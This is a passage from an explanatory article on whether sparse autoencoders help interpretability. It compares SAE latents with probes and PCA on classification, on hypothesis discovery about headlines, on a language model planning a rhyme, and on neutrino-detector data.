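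Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested these possibilities in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). According to Peng and colleagues, the study covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. One classifier used Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token of each text, and another used SAE latents computed from those activations. The researchers repeated the comparison with few examples, with one label much rarer than the other, and with some labels wrong. The SAE classifier didn't outperform the one using activations in any of these settings.

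The settings with scarce or faulty data matter most, because a dictionary of the network's own concepts should have helped there. SAEs added no practical advantage on these tasks, but their latents may still be meaningful, since a classifier on the full activations can do well by combining information from every direction. According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority in response to results like these.

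### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argue that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong tasks. In probing and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and can collect examples of it, so a supervised method can learn exactly that concept. But a researcher who wants to know why some headlines get more clicks doesn't have a concept to start from. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can look for the ones that predict clicks.

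The position paper cites a 2025 study by Movva, one of its co-authors, and colleagues. They trained an SAE on vectors representing whole texts, selected latents that predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, prompting a language model, or using the original vectors without an SAE, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

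A hypothesis of this kind can be tested even if the latent is unreliable. Once researchers have named the concept, they can label the headlines for it directly and check whether those labels predict clicks. If the latent missed half the relevant headlines, the new labels would still include them. An unreliable latent does much more harm in a detector or a steering system, which uses the latent itself.

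However, success at discovery is only weak evidence that SAEs find a network's own concepts, because a latent that reflects a pattern in the headlines is useful whether or not the network uses it. These results are also consistent with the sceptics' explanation that readable latents come from structure in the data. Peng and colleagues' distinction also doesn't explain why steering with a latent often fails to produce the concept in its description.

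Discoveries about a network itself also need interventions. Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues in which a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only after guessing that the model was planning that word.

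The neutrino study compares SAEs with PCA on this kind of task. The SAE had one latent for bright, clean events and another for events dominated by auxiliary pulses, which the detector hadn't fully digitised and are more likely to be noise. PCA found a similar pattern in its tenth component but combined both properties in one direction. A researcher who looked only at the first few components by variance would have missed this component.

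Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues present the separate latents as an advantage of the SAE, but its design may account for some of the separation. A principal component can have positive and negative coefficients, so one component can represent clean events at one end and noisy events at the other. A latent's activity can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least two latents to do the same. The researchers describe brightness and cleanliness as a continuous axis in their data, with many latents following it. The latent for auxiliary pulses passed validation in only one of the four SAEs, while the one for bright, clean events passed in three.

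Linear probes did better than SAE latents when the researchers knew what they wanted to predict. A probe distinguished events with large and small direction errors with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed validation for this task. The SAE still helped the researchers notice that the vectors contained information about event quality that the direction estimate wasn't using. They then trained the network to predict the direction error from the full vectors rather than from the latents. Keeping the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error reduced the median direction error from 51.3 to 3.2 degrees, while keeping the brightest 20% reduced it to 20.2 degrees.
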